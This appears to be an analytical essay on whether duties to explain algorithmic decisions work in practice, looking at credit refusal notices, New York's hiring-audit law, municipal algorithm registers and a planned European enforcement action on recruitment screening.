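For *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sent freedom of information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It concluded that their lists of algorithms were in poor shape, that they had little experience of accounting publicly for how they used algorithms, and that they were not meeting all the requirements of the GDPR. The poor lists matter because a municipality cannot explain the decisions of an algorithm it doesn't know it runs. Bits of Freedom campaigns for compulsory registration of algorithms, so it had an interest in finding problems.

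Individuals can use the GDPR's right of access to ask about their own cases. A study that grades the replies can easily record whether an organisation answered, how quickly, and whether it named the data it had used. Checking whether the replies are accurate is much harder. CK, the Austrian phone customer, could doubt her score only because it contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible low score, she and a researcher would probably have accepted it.

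Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms send the reasons for their content decisions to a large public database. Das and Guha cite research on this and similar databases as evidence that a government can standardise reporting and still get little explanation of context. A researcher can use the database to count how often a platform gives "hate speech" as its reason for removing a post. To find out whether the reason was right, she would also need the post, the platform's rule and some idea of what the moderator or the software had considered.

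### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before most organisations used machine learning, so credit should be the best place to look for lasting effects of explanation duties. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, traces how the duty developed. Lawmakers wanted consumers to be able to improve their credit or fix errors, and they expected lenders to discriminate less if required to explain refusals.

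The lending rules are more precise than most about the reasons a lender must give. The main reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit any main reason, although the regulator advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. One approved method is to name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average.

Maria, for example, was refused a loan after losing nine points for her short time in her job and six for missed card payments. An American lender using this method would name both factors, but it would not have to tell her how many points she lost for each, or that 24 months in the job would have been enough.

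Such a letter can still expose an error. If Maria had worked for the same employer for eight years and the bank had recorded eight months, "length of employment" would surprise her, and she could send proof.

O'Shaughnessy reports opinions, but no counts, on whether many applicants actually correct errors. Some analysts argue that the notices are rarely useful or easy to understand. A convincing test would follow refused applicants and record how many found a mistake, how many reported it, and how many then got the loan.

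The duty is more likely to have influenced lenders. An officer of one lender said it makes developers ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling the world that they rely on a particular variable. O'Shaughnessy also argues that the rules make lenders more cautious, may lead them to prefer interpretable models, and have created a market for software built to comply. A change in the model itself would be the fourth result, and it would help even applicants who throw the letter away.

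The evidence that the duty to give reasons leads lenders to prefer simple models comes from people in and around the industry, not from a comparison of lenders with and without the duty. From 2011, federal guidance on model risk also encouraged banks to document their models and let independent staff challenge them, which is easier with a model that people can read. A bank's preference for simple models could come from that guidance, the duty to give reasons, or habit.

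The regulator's reading of the duty has also changed with political leadership. Under the first Trump administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed that the rules were flexible enough for AI. In May 2022, under President Biden, it warned lenders that they could not excuse a poor explanation by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. It added that reasons taken from an approximate model, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, might not be accurate enough. Lenders had much less reason to keep their models simple if they expected the first reading rather than the second.

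### How well firms understand their own models

A lender can give accurate reasons only if it knows them. O'Shaughnessy summarises research which found that data scientists who use explanation software are often confused and disagree about what the results mean. They typically apply several methods to the same model. When the methods give different results, the data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them, and tend to favour those they consider well founded or that match their intuition.

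Disagreement between explanation methods is a serious problem for a duty to state the principal reasons. Suppose one method ranks Maria's missed payments first and another the number of her recent credit applications. A data scientist who expects missed payments to matter will probably trust the first method. The letter will then sound sensible to the bank, Maria and a regulator, whether or not it describes what the model did. The risk is smaller with an additive scorecard, because the bank can read the points directly.

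A survey could test whether firms understand their models by giving staff real cases, asking them to predict how the score would change if one fact were different, and then running the model to check. This would be better than asking firms directly, because a confident firm may be wrong. Regulators could use the same method to check the reasons that lenders have already sent out.

### Cause and effect

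Hardly any of this evidence can show what an explanation duty caused. Local Law 144 took effect on the same day for every employer it covered, and there is no comparable search from before the law to set against the students' results. The employers without open jobs in New York City are a poor comparison group because many of them may hire there at other times. Of these employers, 3% had a published audit, compared with 5% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

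Researchers could better test the law's effect by comparing vacancies at the same companies in New York City and in a city without such a law, before and after the start date. If employers dropped their tools only in New York, the law was probably responsible. To test registers, a government could add randomly chosen groups of departments at different times and compare how many systems each group changed or withdrew.

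The counts can be too low or too high. Some firms hide audits or send notices only to applicants, so researchers miss them. Other firms make the law look more effective than it is by publishing audits it does not require, perhaps to reassure customers or because an auditor sold them the service. One employer published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

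### The case for blaming enforcement

Supporters of explanation duties can reply that the results are weak because enforcement is weak, and that New York City has shown only that employers ignore a law when nobody checks. The evidence supports much of this argument. Gerchick and her co-authors, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and the state auditors found far more possible problems than the city had. Dutch public bodies have no general duty to register, so the gaps in their register are not evidence against a compulsory one.

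Enforcement would mainly produce more notices and fill in missing details, such as the date when an employer first used a tool. It would do much less about weaknesses the law permits. An employer could still publish an audit based largely on other companies' candidates, or fall outside the law by giving its managers the predominant role. Candidates would still receive no reasons for their rejections. Fixing these weaknesses would require a different law. The state proposals that Fisher Phillips describes would close the gap in scope and let applicants sue both employers and tool suppliers.

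The effect of a duty can also remain uncertain after a large penalty. Uber, for example, had already ended the practices for which the Dutch authority fined it.

Researchers could use New York City's promised improvements to test the enforcement argument. If the department starts to investigate employers and impose fines, they could repeat the search of the same 391 companies. A large rise in published audits would support the argument. If more employers instead said that the law did not apply to them, the definition would be the main problem.

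### The 2027 action on recruitment

Europe's data protection authorities may soon provide better evidence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates their work, announced on 11 November 2026 that its next joint enforcement action will concern automated decisions in recruitment. The authorities will examine candidate-screening software, including AI, and how employers respect the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing and the related right of access. The action will start during 2027, and national authorities can choose whether to take part.

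Unlike the students in New York, these authorities have legal powers to demand information. They can ask an employer which tools it uses, how often recruiters depart from the ranking, and what it tells people who ask for an explanation. They could therefore establish how many employers use such tools, the figure that *Null Compliance* lacked. If an employer claims that a person makes the decision, they could also check its records of how long that person spent on each application.

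If the authorities mainly investigate employers that have attracted complaints, they will find more breaches than are typical. If they send questionnaires, the least careful employers may give the least reliable answers. A random sample with some inspections would avoid both problems. The authorities could also track a set of access requests from rejected candidates, recording whether the employer replied, whether the reply matched what the software had done, and whether anyone reconsidered the application.
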